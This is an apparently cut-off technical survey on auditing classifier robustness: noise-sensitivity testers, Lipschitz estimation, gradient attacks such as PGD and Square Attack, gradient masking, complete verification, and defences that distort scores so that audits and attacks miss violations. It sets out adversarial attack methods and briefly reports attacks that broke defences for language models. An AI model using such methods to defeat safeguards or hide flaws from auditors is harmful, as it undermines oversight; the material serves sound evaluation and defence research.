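Neeman (2013), in *Testing surface area with arbitrary accuracy*, relates surface area to noise sensitivity. Let A be the set of images that the classifier labels "cat". Draw an image X uniformly at random from all possible ones, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2t) to every value to get Y. (For mathematical convenience, a value that passes 1 starts again at 0.) The label can't change unless the straight line from X to Y crosses the boundary of A. The expected number of crossings is the surface area times the average distance moved at right angles to the boundary, which is 2√(t/π). Therefore

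noise sensitivity ≤ 2√(t/π) · surface area

A high noise sensitivity thus proves that the surface area is large. The surface area can also be large when the noise sensitivity is low, because the boundary can be extremely crinkled in one tiny place that random noise rarely reaches. Neeman proves that, for small t, such places are essentially the only exception. Relabelling a small share of the images is enough to make the surface area at most slightly larger than the value estimated from the noise sensitivity.

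The tester takes a target area S, a slack a and a share of exceptions ε. It sets t = (εa/S)², draws 7S²/(a³ε) pairs, and accepts if the share of pairs with different labels is below or close to what an area of S would allow. With probability at least 2/3 in each case, it accepts if the surface area is at most S, and rejects if the area would still be at least (1 + a)S no matter which share ε of the images were relabelled.

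For example, a rule that splits the images on whether one colour value is above 0.5 has a surface area of 2, because the label changes at 0.5 and again where the faces at 0 and 1 touch. With S = 2, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the tester needs 2.8 million pairs, or 5.6 million queries, which take about an hour and a half at a thousand a second. It accepts if at most 0.115% of the pairs have different labels. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. By comparison, Neeman cites a method that estimates surface area without allowing exceptions. It applies to boundaries with some regularity and needs on the order of ε^(−2d) samples, which is 10^40 for ten inputs and ε = 0.01.

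A pass is limited evidence for the auditor because, as with uniform testing on a grid, every photograph could fall within the 1% that the tester may ignore. Neeman extends the result to other distributions, including all log-concave ones, but photographs don't follow a log-concave distribution. If they did, an even blend of two photographs would be at least as likely as the less likely of the two.

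### Smoothness from Gaussian averaging

To prove his theorem, Neeman first averages the labels over Gaussian noise, as in randomized smoothing. This turns a discontinuous function into a smooth one.

Take any function with values between 0 and 1, and replace its value at each point by the average over a cloud of noisy copies with standard deviation σ. When the point moves by a distance r, the old and new clouds still overlap, which limits the change. As in the smoothing certificate, the worst case is a flat boundary, here halfway between the two positions, with the function at 0 on the old side and 1 on the new. The average then changes by

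2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 ≤ r/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · r/σ

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. So the averaged function is Lipschitz with a constant of about 0.4/σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.25, however erratic the original is and however many inputs it has.

This slope bound follows from the noise rather than from an assumption about the model, so it isn't circular. But it applies only to the averaged model, and the auditor needs many queries to estimate each of that model's values. Covering a neighbourhood in 3,072 dimensions is also still impossible.

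Averaging is more useful for claims about the model as a whole. De, Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Is your function low-dimensional?*, test whether a two-class model with Gaussian inputs depends on only k directions in the input space, so that moving an input perpendicular to all of them never changes its label. Without a limit on the surface area of the boundary between the classes, no finite number of queries is enough, even with two input variables and one direction. For example, suppose a plane is divided into thin parallel strips and each strip is labeled at random. The labels depend on only one direction, but an auditor with few queries will rarely hit the same strip at two distant points, so the answers look random in every direction.

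If the surface area is at most s, the test needs a number of queries that is polynomial in k, s and 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The test first checks the surface area with Neeman's tester. If the area is small, averaging changes the model only a little, and the averaged model has slopes, which the labels lack. If the model depends on only k directions, all the slopes lie within those directions. Estimating even one slope in full would take more queries as the number of inputs grows, so De and colleagues instead estimate the inner products between slopes at different random points, which takes far fewer. They use a table of these products to find how many independent directions there are.

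Real classifiers are unlikely to ignore any direction completely. *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2020) therefore gives a tolerant version, which estimates how closely any smooth function of k directions can match the model. It takes k^poly(s/ε) queries, where poly is some polynomial, and this again doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

If an image classifier depended on only ten known directions, the covering argument would require (r/η)^10 queries instead of (r/η)^3072. But passing these tests doesn't justify using the smaller number, because a model that passes may still depend on other directions for a small share of inputs, and those inputs could contain violations.

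### Estimating slopes from samples

An auditor could also estimate the Lipschitz constant directly by querying many inputs and taking the steepest slope between any two. The true constant is the least upper bound on the slopes between all pairs of inputs, so the estimate is a lower bound. It can only stay the same or rise as the auditor adds queries.

Dölz and colleagues estimate the modulus of continuity ω(t), the largest change in output between any two inputs at most t apart, instead of a single Lipschitz constant. This is often closer to what an auditor wants to know than a slope is. For example, tanh has a steepest slope of 1, so the Lipschitz condition alone only limits its change on the range from −100 to 100 to 200, though the function never changes by more than 2. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, but its modulus on the range from 0 to 1 is √t.

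Their discrete modulus of continuity is the same quantity calculated from a sample. The auditor queries N inputs, then computes the distance and the change in output for every pair. 10,000 queries give about 50 million pairs. For larger samples, a faster version shuffles the inputs, divides them into batches and compares only pairs within the same batch.

If every input is within r/2 of a sampled one, and r is at most t, the discrete modulus underestimates the true ω(t) by at most 3ω(r). This guarantee has the same two problems as the covering argument: the sample must cover the input space, and the error bound depends on ω(r), which is unknown.

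Dölz and colleagues also bound the error of estimates that divide the change in output by some function of the distance. When that function is the distance itself, as it is for the Lipschitz constant, the bound is useless because it includes the term 4ω(r)/q, where q is the smallest distance between two sampled inputs. Since q can't exceed r in a sample this dense, the term approaches at least four times the Lipschitz constant as r shrinks, which is larger than any possible underestimate.

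In the experiments, the estimates are often good. For a linear model of house prices, the steepest observed slope was 1.11 and the true constant was 1.12. For the three-layer network mentioned above, ECLipsE, a method that uses the weights and is meant to give an upper bound, reported 4.10. The observed slope was 5.22, so 4.10 can't be an upper bound. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the estimate was 0.179 with batches of 10 images and 0.242 when all 70,000 images were compared with each other, so the choice of pairs alone changed the estimate by 35%.

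Dölz and colleagues use the curves mainly to compare a network with its training data. For a classifier, the data's curve is zero up to the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and then jumps. A well-trained network's curve roughly follows the data's curve, while the curves of overfitted and underfitted networks differ from it in recognisable ways.

For local robustness, the choice of inputs is a bigger problem than the number of pairs. Two random images with 3,072 values are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, but HopSkipJump changed labels at a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries. If a sample contains no two images that close, the discrete modulus at 0.56 is zero for any model, so an auditor has to add close pairs deliberately.

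In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) sample the slope at single points instead of comparing pairs. This requires gradients, so an auditor who sees only scores can't use it. Their simplest method draws random inputs and keeps the steepest gradient. An adaptive version divides the input space into regions and samples more often from those with steep or highly variable gradients and those it has rarely sampled. Both give lower bounds on the true constant. The adaptive estimate converges to it as the number of samples grows, but Nazarov and colleagues don't prove how fast.

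They tested both methods on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. On a network with a single hidden layer of eight units, 5,000 samples came within 0.007% of the true constant. The results were worse for a network with two hidden layers of twenty:

| Method | Estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation from the weights | 349.7 | 6 seconds |
| 150,000 random samples | 277.2 (21% too low) | 12 seconds |
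| 150,000 adaptive samples | 290.1 (17% too low) | 45 seconds |

For a network with five hidden layers, the exact calculation didn't finish within five minutes. Nazarov and colleagues got an estimate of 94.1 from 100,000 samples, while a method that uses the weights gave an upper bound of 429.1. The true constant could be anywhere between the two, so an auditor who had only the samples wouldn't know whether the estimate was nearly right or less than a quarter of the true value.

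### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so no real model has continuous inputs. A 32-bit number can take about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1. An auditor could query all of them in about twelve days for a model with one input, but doing the same for a model with two inputs would take 36 million years. Grid testers need fewer queries, because their query count grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels.

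Rounding of the outputs matters more in practice. Arora and colleagues model it by assuming that each answer may differ from the true value by up to a fixed amount τ. If a service rounds scores to two decimals, τ is 0.005. The slope measured between two inputs a distance h apart can then be wrong by up to 2τ/h.

Suppose two images differ in one colour value by 1/255, and their scores are 0.6149 and 0.6151. The true slope between them is 0.05, but the service returns 0.61 and 0.62, which gives a slope of 2.55. To avoid false accusations, the auditor should report a violation only if the returned scores differ by more than c · h + 2τ. Certificates need a similar allowance. A margin is the difference between two scores, so in the covering argument each returned margin must be below −(Lη + 2τ).

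Moving the inputs further apart reduces the rounding error in the slope but can hide steep changes over short distances. If scores are rounded to two decimals, measuring a slope to within 0.1 requires inputs at least 0.1 apart. When inputs are closer than that, the auditor can be sure of a violation only if the change in score is too large to be due to rounding.

Some tests need far more precision than any service provides. Arora and colleagues study whether a function depends on only a few of its inputs, or is a polynomial with few terms. These tests need precise answers because rounding can completely hide an input with a very small effect. For n inputs, their test for polynomials requires τ to be below 1/2^(2^n). With thirty inputs, each answer would have to be accurate to more than a billion binary digits, or about 134 megabytes.

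## What access to gradients and weights adds

No practical number of score queries can cover an image's neighbourhood, so auditors may ask the provider for the output's gradients as well as its value, or for the model's weights. Gradients let auditors search for violations with far fewer queries, but they can't prove that none exist. An auditor who has the weights can prove this, but only for networks that are small by today's standards.

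### What a gradient query saves

One gradient query returns all 3,072 slopes of the margin, which an auditor who sees only scores would need 3,073 queries to measure. Answering it takes the provider only a few times as much computation as returning a score, because the computer works backwards through the network once instead of running it thousands of times.

Estimating the gradient from random directions takes fewer queries but gives a poor estimate. With a hundred directions, a short step along the estimated gradient raises the margin by only 18% as much as the same step along the true gradient.

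Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the true gradient. Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack in 2017. To look for a violation, the auditor does the following:

1. Start from a random image in the neighbourhood.
2. Query the gradient of the margin.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has left the neighbourhood or the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
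5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Twenty steps take 20 gradient queries, or 61,460 score queries if the auditor measures every slope by finite differences. Madry and colleagues tested, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy fell from about 87% to 50% after seven steps and to 46% after twenty.

Good score-based attacks don't measure every slope, so the practical gain is smaller than these counts imply. The table compares Square Attack, which uses only scores, with gradient attacks on the same networks. The first row, from Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, is for a network by Carmon and colleagues that labels about 90% of unaltered images correctly. The other two rows are Andriushchenko and colleagues' results on digits.

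| Defended network and neighbourhood | Accuracy under Square Attack | Accuracy under gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | About 67% (5,000 queries) | About 61% (a few hundred gradients) |
| Digits, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 88.25% (50 restarts of 20,000 queries) | 88.13% (best published attack) |
| Digits, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 2.4% (10,000 queries) | 36.0% (100 random starts) |

On CIFAR-10, the score-based attack succeeded on about four-fifths as many images as the gradient attack and used at least ten times as many queries. An auditor without gradients would have overstated this network's robustness by about six percentage points. For the network in the last row, the auditor with gradients would have made the larger mistake, because that network's gradients are misleading.

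### Why the lower bound survives

A gradient describes the model at one point, so the spike from the previous section can still hide between queries if it is shaped to leave no trace in the slopes. Suppose every queried image had a margin of −0.4 with all slopes zero. To add a bump of radius r between them, let t be the distance from its centre and add the following to the margin:

- βr²/4 − βt²/2 if t is at most r/2
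- β(r − t)²/2 if t is between r/2 and r
- nothing if t is larger than r

At the edge of the bump, both its height and its slope are zero. Every image outside the bump therefore has the same margin and gradient in both models, so the auditor can't tell them apart from queries there. Second or third derivatives don't help either, because a smoother bump can make those zero at the edge too.

The constant β limits the curvature, or how fast the slopes can change. An auditor who knows β can rule out narrow bumps. A bump must be at least 0.4 high to change the label, so its radius must be at least 2√(0.4/β), which is 0.2 if β is 40. The queries must therefore leave no ball of radius 0.2 empty. For a neighbourhood of radius 0.4, this takes at least 2^3072 queries, or about 10^925.

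The steepest slope on this bump is 4, the same limit used in the previous section's covering example, where any gap wider than 0.1 could hide a violation. Knowing the curvature limit doubles the permitted gap, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The auditor also needs a known curvature limit, and many image networks have none because they consist of linear pieces whose slopes jump where the pieces meet.

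The same argument gives a bound for global optimisation, which here means finding the highest margin anywhere in the input space. Suppose the auditor wants to know it to within less than ε. Bumps of height ε have radius 2√(ε/β), and separate ones fit into a grid of about

(β / 16ε)^(d/2)

cells, where d is the number of inputs. Any method that leaves a cell unqueried can miss the bump in it, whether or not the answers include gradients. With β = 40 and ε = 0.1, there are 5^d cells: 25 for two inputs, 9.8 million for ten, and about 10^2147 for the image classifier.

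Access to gradients can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about 3,073 at most, because an auditor with precise scores can approximate any gradient with that many queries. This reduction helps with an attack that needs twenty gradients, but a proof that needs 10^925 queries would still be infeasible.

Much better guarantees are available for convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no separate valleys. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, including his fast gradient method. After k queries, this method reaches a value within 2βR²/(k + 1)² of the minimum, where R is the distance from the starting point to the solution. With β = 40 and R = 1, 28 gradients give an accuracy of 0.1, however many inputs there are. The corresponding bound for a method that uses only function values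 is larger by a factor equal to the number of inputs. A deep network's margin is generally neither convex nor concave, so neither guarantee applies to the auditor's search.

### Derivative queries in property testing

Property testers are allowed to miss rare violations of smoothness, so they don't have to find every one. Whether gradients help them is a separate question, and the closest results are about monotonicity rather than smoothness.

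Ferreira Pinto (2023), in *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L¹ Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions*, studies functions on [0,1]^n. An example would be a loan model whose thirty features are numbers between 0 and 1. The function is monotone if raising features never lowers the output. Its distance from monotone is the smallest average change that would make it so:

dist(f) = the smallest possible average of |f(x) − g(x)| over all monotone functions g

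Ferreira Pinto assumes that f is L-Lipschitz under ℓ1 distance. A partial-derivative query takes a point and one feature and returns the slope of f at that point for that feature, so a full gradient requires n such queries, one per feature.

The tester picks a random point and a random feature, and rejects the function if the slope along that feature is negative. It needs on the order of nL/ε queries. When Ferreira Pinto adapts an earlier tester that uses function values to this setting, that tester needs on the order of n²L/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

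The proof sorts the function's values into increasing order. For a function of one feature whose drops sum to D, this changes the values by at most 2D on average. For several features, the proof sorts the values along every line in the direction of the first feature, then the second, and so on. Sorting in one direction never increases the change needed to sort in the others. The distance from monotone is therefore at most twice the sum of the downhill slopes across features, averaged over all points. Since no slope is steeper than L, a function that is more than ε from monotone must slope downhill for at least a fraction ε/(2nL) of all combinations of point and feature. With 30 features, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that fraction is one in 600, and about 1,800 queries give a 95% chance of finding a downhill slope.

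Most of the factor-of-n improvement comes from exploiting the Lipschitz assumption, not from access to derivatives. The earlier tester has to work for every function with a bounded range. The derivative tester uses only the sign of each slope, and Ferreira Pinto points out that two value queries close together give the same information if the function's curvature is limited. Full gradients could save more. To show that partial-derivative testers need nL/ε queries, Ferreira Pinto uses functions in which only one unknown feature ever has a negative slope. A gradient query would check all the features at once.

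Even a tester that uses both values and derivatives and chooses its queries adaptively needs on the order of (L/ε)^(n/(n+1)) queries when n is fixed. The proof uses a dip hidden in an otherwise flat function, an inverted version of the bump above. The bound is far smaller than in the worst-case search because a dip must be wide to affect the average, and only a limited number of wide dips can fit.

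*Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, 2024) gives a second tester, which checks whether raising a random group of features together lowers the output. The tester picks the group's expected size at random from all the features, half of them, a quarter of them and so on. If M is the Lipschitz constant under ℓ2 distance, it takes about √n · M²/ε² queries for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs fewer queries than the first tester when ε/M is above 1/√n, which is about 0.18 for 30 features and 0.018 for 3,072. Nobody has shown that other kinds of tester need as many queries.

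These results apply to smoothness only by analogy. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri group monotonicity with the Lipschitz property as "bounded derivative" properties, and *Lₚ-Testers for Bounded Derivative Properties on Product Distributions* (2014) extends the idea to distances that account for the size of the changes. Both works deal with grids and value queries. There appears to be no published result on testing the Lipschitz property on [0,1]^n with gradient queries.

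An obvious test is to query the gradient at random points and reject the model if any slope exceeds c. This is easy to justify for a model with one input. Reducing every steeper slope to c makes the model c-Lipschitz and changes no output by more than the total excess slope. If no slope exceeds 1 and the claim is c = 0.1, about 270 queries give a 95% chance of rejecting any model whose outputs differ by more than 0.01 on average from those of every 0.1-Lipschitz function. With several inputs, the reduced slopes usually aren't the gradient of any single function, so a proof would need a different way to repair the model. The argument also assumes a limit on the slopes in advance, so it has the same circularity as the covering argument.

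### Gradients that mislead

Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attack. Suppose a provider rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the image reaches the network. Tiny changes to the image then almost never affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Slightly larger changes may still reveal all the same violations.

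Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full access, without offering a proof. Seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, using a different remedy for each cause:

- Some defences included a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. The attackers ran this step as normal but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
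- Others resized or otherwise changed the image at random, so that each gradient pointed somewhere different. The attackers averaged the gradients over many random draws.
- A third type passed the image through a long chain of computation, along which the gradients shrank to nothing or blew up. The attackers rewrote the problem to avoid the chain, or approximated it.

Accuracy fell to 0% for ImageNet classifiers protected by random resizing and padding, which had looked like a strong defence. It fell to 9% on CIFAR-10 with PixelDefend, a defence that first moves each image towards ones that resemble the training data.

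To use the first remedy, an auditor must know which step is at fault and be able to replace it. An auditor who can only request gradients through the provider's interface can't do that, so gradient queries are much weaker than access to the code and weights. Such an auditor can still look for signs of masking. Athalye and colleagues list several: a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does, random sampling finds violations that the gradient attack missed, or an attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images. The digit classifier whose accuracy fell to 2.4% under Square Attack shows the second sign.

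Masking also affects CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. Like the covering argument, it turns a margin and a slope limit into a safe distance, but it estimates the limit by sampling:

1. Draw many batches of random images from the neighbourhood and query the gradient at each image.
2. Record the steepest gradient in each batch.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for maxima that has an upper end, and take that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant.
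4. Divide the size of the margin by this constant, and report the result or the sampling radius, whichever is smaller.

With 500 batches of 1,024 images, this takes 512,000 gradient queries for each pair of classes. The measure of steepness has to match the measure of distance. The auditor adds up the sizes of all 3,072 slopes for ℓ∞ changes and uses only the largest for ℓ1 changes.

Extrapolating beyond the steepest observed gradient improves on just reporting it, but relies on the sampled gradients being typical. Goodfellow objected in 2018 that a model that rounds its inputs would have an estimated constant of zero, and so would get the highest possible score regardless of its violations. Weng and colleagues replied that an auditor can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues do. Making that replacement again requires access to more than gradients.

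CLEVER can also fail on ordinary networks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Jordan and Dimakis in which CLEVER gave inaccurate results in parts of the input space, even for small networks, and could significantly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. An underestimate is the dangerous error because it makes the reported safe radius too large. CLEVER's estimate may therefore point to fragile models, but an auditor shouldn't report it as a certificate.

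Researchers now test defences by combining attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly because masked gradients don't affect that attack. Researchers are also expected to design an attack specifically for the defence they are testing. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks for thirteen published defences and overcame all of them. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and reached success rates above 90% against most.

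### Proofs from the weights

The bump argument applies to anyone who sees only a model's answers, however detailed. Someone who reads the weights can rule out bumps that the network doesn't contain. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a similar development in optimisation. By the mid-1980s, researchers had proved lower bounds for methods that use only values and gradients, and found methods that matched those bounds. Interior-point methods then outperformed these "optimal" methods by using the problem's formula, which meant the lower bounds didn't apply to them.

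Many networks consist of linear calculations and units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that such a network keeps its label throughout a neighbourhood or finds a violation. A common method is branch and bound:

1. Work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on the values each unit can take anywhere in the neighbourhood.
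2. If the resulting upper limit on the margin is below zero, the label can't change, and the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit whose input could be positive or negative. Treat the two possibilities as separate cases and repeat the calculation for each.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the margin is their sum minus 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so the first calculation gives an upper limit of 0.5, which doesn't rule out a positive margin. But if x is zero or positive, the second unit is zero and the margin is at most −0.5. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and the same limit holds. Checking these two cases therefore proves that the margin is negative for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

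The method always finishes, because once every unit's case is settled, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. But k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases. Thirty could produce 1.07 billion, the number of applicants in the loan example. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter limits. Zhou and colleagues list three ways to enclose the possible values: boxes, zonotopes (a type of symmetric polytope) and general polytopes. Each is more accurate than the last but takes longer to compute.

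The number of undecided units matters more than the total size of the network. It grows with the radius, and some training methods are designed to keep it low. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and image classifiers with millions of parameters. The competition has also used VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters, but allowed only very small changes to the input. In 2025 and 2026, complete verification still worked only for small and medium-sized networks and was far from handling large language models.

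Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and Zhou and colleagues note that even a good approximation is hard to compute. They divide existing methods into those that scale to large networks but offer no guarantee and those that offer a guarantee but don't scale.

A proof about real numbers may also fail on a computer that rounds them. Zhou and colleagues found rounding errors in an existing method whose theory was sound. Their own program calculates with intervals and always rounds the endpoints outwards, so each interval contains the true value.

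### Reading a sample of the weights

An auditor with access to the weights may not need to read all of them. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) study testers that read one weight per query. Their basic network takes n yes/no inputs, has one layer of m ReLUs, and outputs yes or no. Among other questions, they ask whether the network outputs "no" on every input, which is NP-hard to decide exactly.

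Their tester picks a random sample of inputs and hidden units, reads the weights that connect them, and checks whether this small network, with a suitable correction, always outputs "no". The number of weights it reads is on the order of

ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶

where λ is the permitted chance of error. This doesn't depend on the size of the network. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/3, however, it comes to about 12 million before constants, while a network with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has only about 3 million weights. The result matters for very large networks, or as theory.

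The tester has to reject only networks that are far from always outputting "no". A network is far if more than a share ε of its weights would have to change for it to output "yes" on at most a share δ of inputs. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that are far in this sense, so their tester rejects them, but an auditor who samples random inputs would need exponentially many queries to catch them. In these networks, "yes" outputs are extremely rare, but their cause is spread across many weights. The worrying case for robustness is a flaw that changing a few weights would remove, because a network with such a flaw counts as close, and the tester may accept it.

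The guarantees weaken under stricter conditions. A tester that must never reject a good network has to read at least on the order of m weights. If δ is measured under an unknown distribution of applicants instead of the uniform one, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

Czumaj and Sohler test whether a network computes "always no" and whether it computes the function that says "yes" to anyone with at least one "yes" answer. They extend the results to networks with more layers and outputs. They don't test smoothness, and their definition of distance may be too loose for that. They prove that every network of the basic kind is close to computing one of these two functions. Both are almost constant, and the second changes its label only around the applicant who answers "no" to everything, so even a very erratic network could count as close to a robust one.

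### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for rigorous audits. There are so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and they are likely to miss unusual failures. With queries alone, they also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it to check for dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

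One proposed answer to the security objection to sharing weights is "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. The provider could offer this through a programming interface or in a secure room, backed by legal agreements.

Cen and Alur call query access the minimum for an audit. One reason is that a query tests the model in use. Their other reasons are mostly practical. The provider doesn't have to reveal its technology. The same audit works on different types of model, and the procedure stays valid when the provider changes its training methods. Queries are also cheap enough to repeat regularly, and auditors can use them to test situations that haven't yet occurred.

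Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that some audits need more than query access. Cen and Alur say that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they suggest adding other information, such as the model's output probabilities, where an audit needs it. They object to requiring full access to the whole training process in every case. Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access where an audit needs a higher level of scrutiny. The two groups disagree mainly about how often audits will need that scrutiny.

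How much gradients and weights add to an audit of local robustness depends on the claim being tested. If the lender claims that a random one-feature change alters at most 1% of decisions, 299 pairs without a changed decision are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. Gradients don't exist for that model's yes/no features, and reading the weights would mainly save a few hundred queries, so this case supports Cen and Alur. If the claim is that no change to an image within a certain radius alters its label, queries can refute it but can't prove it without a strong assumption. Casper and colleagues have the better argument for this kind of claim, because an attack without gradients may also overstate the model's accuracy under attack by several points.

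The case for full access is weaker for the largest models. Nobody can currently verify a large language model completely, so full access gives an auditor better searches but no proof that a whole neighbourhood is safe. An auditor who has access only to gradients can also wrongly pass a model by running PGD alone. A provider that offers gradient access should therefore also let the auditor replace parts of the model. The "de facto white-box" arrangement would allow this without releasing the weights.

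## When the model's answers mislead the auditor

The query counts so far are based on the assumptions that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, that the provider passes this answer on unaltered, and that customers use the same model as the auditor. If any of these assumptions fails, the auditor can reach a wrong verdict even if the calculation is correct.

### Random outputs

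Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "decline". A language model's output is often partly random, so the same application can get different answers. If the model approves an applicant 90% of the time, two identical copies of her application get different decisions 18% of the time. An auditor who compared one answer for each version of an application could report a noise sensitivity of 18% for a model whose decisions don't depend on the changed feature.

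An auditor can detect a model that answers the same input differently by sending that input several times. If 59 copies all get the same answer, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the other answer has a probability below 5%. A provider may return a stored answer to a repeated input, so the auditor should spread the repeats over time and several accounts.

Repeats also let the auditor subtract the model's own variation. Let p be the probability that the model approves an application x, and q the probability that it approves the changed version y. Two copies of x get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), two copies of y with probability 2q(1 − q), and one copy of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

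[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The auditor can therefore query both versions twice for each of many applicants and subtract the rate of disagreement within versions from the rate between them. If the changed feature has no effect, the result is zero apart from sampling error. But if it changes every applicant's chance of approval by 5 percentage points, the result is only 0.0025, which is easy to miss.

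To detect such a change for one particular applicant, the auditor has to estimate p and q separately. The number of times to query each version is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the change or 1.64 for a 95% chance.

| Change in the probability of approval | Queries per version, 80% chance of detection | Queries per version, 95% chance of detection |
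|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | 1,562 | 2,586 |
| From 80% to 85% | 903 | 1,495 |
| From 90% to 95% | 432 | 715 |

Comparing an applicant with all thirty of her neighbours takes 31 queries if the model's answers are deterministic. If they are random, it takes about 98,000 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting any given change in the probability of an answer from 50% to 55%. That number allows for a stricter threshold for each comparison, which keeps the overall chance of a false accusation at 5%. The auditor should alternate between the applicant's original input x and its neighbours, because if all the copies of x go first, a change in the model halfway through looks like sensitivity to the input.

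The claim also needs rewording, because "Changing one answer never changes the decision" is false for almost any randomized model. The lender could instead promise that changing one answer moves the probability of approval by at most 5 percentage points.

### Defences that disturb the scores

Providers sometimes alter a model's scores to protect it from attackers. A score-based attack keeps a change to an image if the scores move towards a different label, so distorting these small movements can send the search in the wrong direction.

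The simplest distortion is random noise. Suppose the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin. To detect a change of 0.002, as in the earlier slope example, the auditor must average about 9,800 answers for each of the two images. This is slow, but it works as long as the noise is new each time. Two defences from 2026 prevent averaging from removing the distortion by changing the scores in a fixed way, so repeating a query returns the same distorted answer.

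*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the reported gap between the model's two highest scores. It divides the range of possible gaps into intervals, and each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the reported gap grows as the true gap grows, and in the strips between them it shrinks. With intervals of 0.1 and one possible choice of the other settings, when the true gap falls from 0.445 to 0.415, the reported gap rises from 0.428 to 0.458. An attacker who has brought the image closer to a new label therefore sees the gap widen and undoes the change.

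The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the model's internal derivatives to compute the direction an attacker is looking for. It then adjusts the class scores so that their slope points as far from that direction as possible, within a limit on the total distortion. The paper reports lower success rates for score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

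Neither defence changes the label of any image, so the model's robust accuracy, robust risk and noise sensitivity stay the same. Only the accuracy under attack rises, because the attack misses more of the violations that are still there.

Dashed Line Defense can even make the scores less smooth. At the edge of a strip, the gap it reports jumps, sometimes by nearly the length of an interval, however small the change to the image. Fu and colleagues prove that if small changes move every score by less than ε without the defence, they move it by less than ε plus twice the interval length with the defence. But a model that satisfies a Lipschitz claim about its scores without the defence can still violate it with the defence on.

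The Gradient Confusion paper also claims to prove that its defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. The theorem gives an upper limit on how far such an attack can be from finishing after a given number of steps, and the defence raises that limit. A higher upper limit doesn't show that the attack takes longer, so the evidence for the slowdown is experimental.

An auditor can check for such defences by adapting the attack. Fu and colleagues adapted one to an earlier defence called AAA, which also raises and lowers the reported gap. Their attack tries to shrink the gap until progress stops, then tries to widen it, and keeps alternating. This reduced the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. They designed Dashed Line Defense to withstand this tactic and report that it outperforms AAA even against adapted attacks.

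A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump is a more general check, because the defences don't change the labels. It takes more queries, roughly ninety times as many in the earlier comparison on ResNet-50. If it fools the model on images where a score-based attack with a large query budget failed, the auditor should suspect distorted scores or gradient masking, which produces the same result. The auditor can also ask the provider to switch the defence off, which takes no queries but depends on the provider's honesty.

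Fu and colleagues mention another family of defences that search the query history for attacks. A robustness audit sends many near-copies of the same input, as an attack does, so it could trigger these defences too.

### A special model for the auditor

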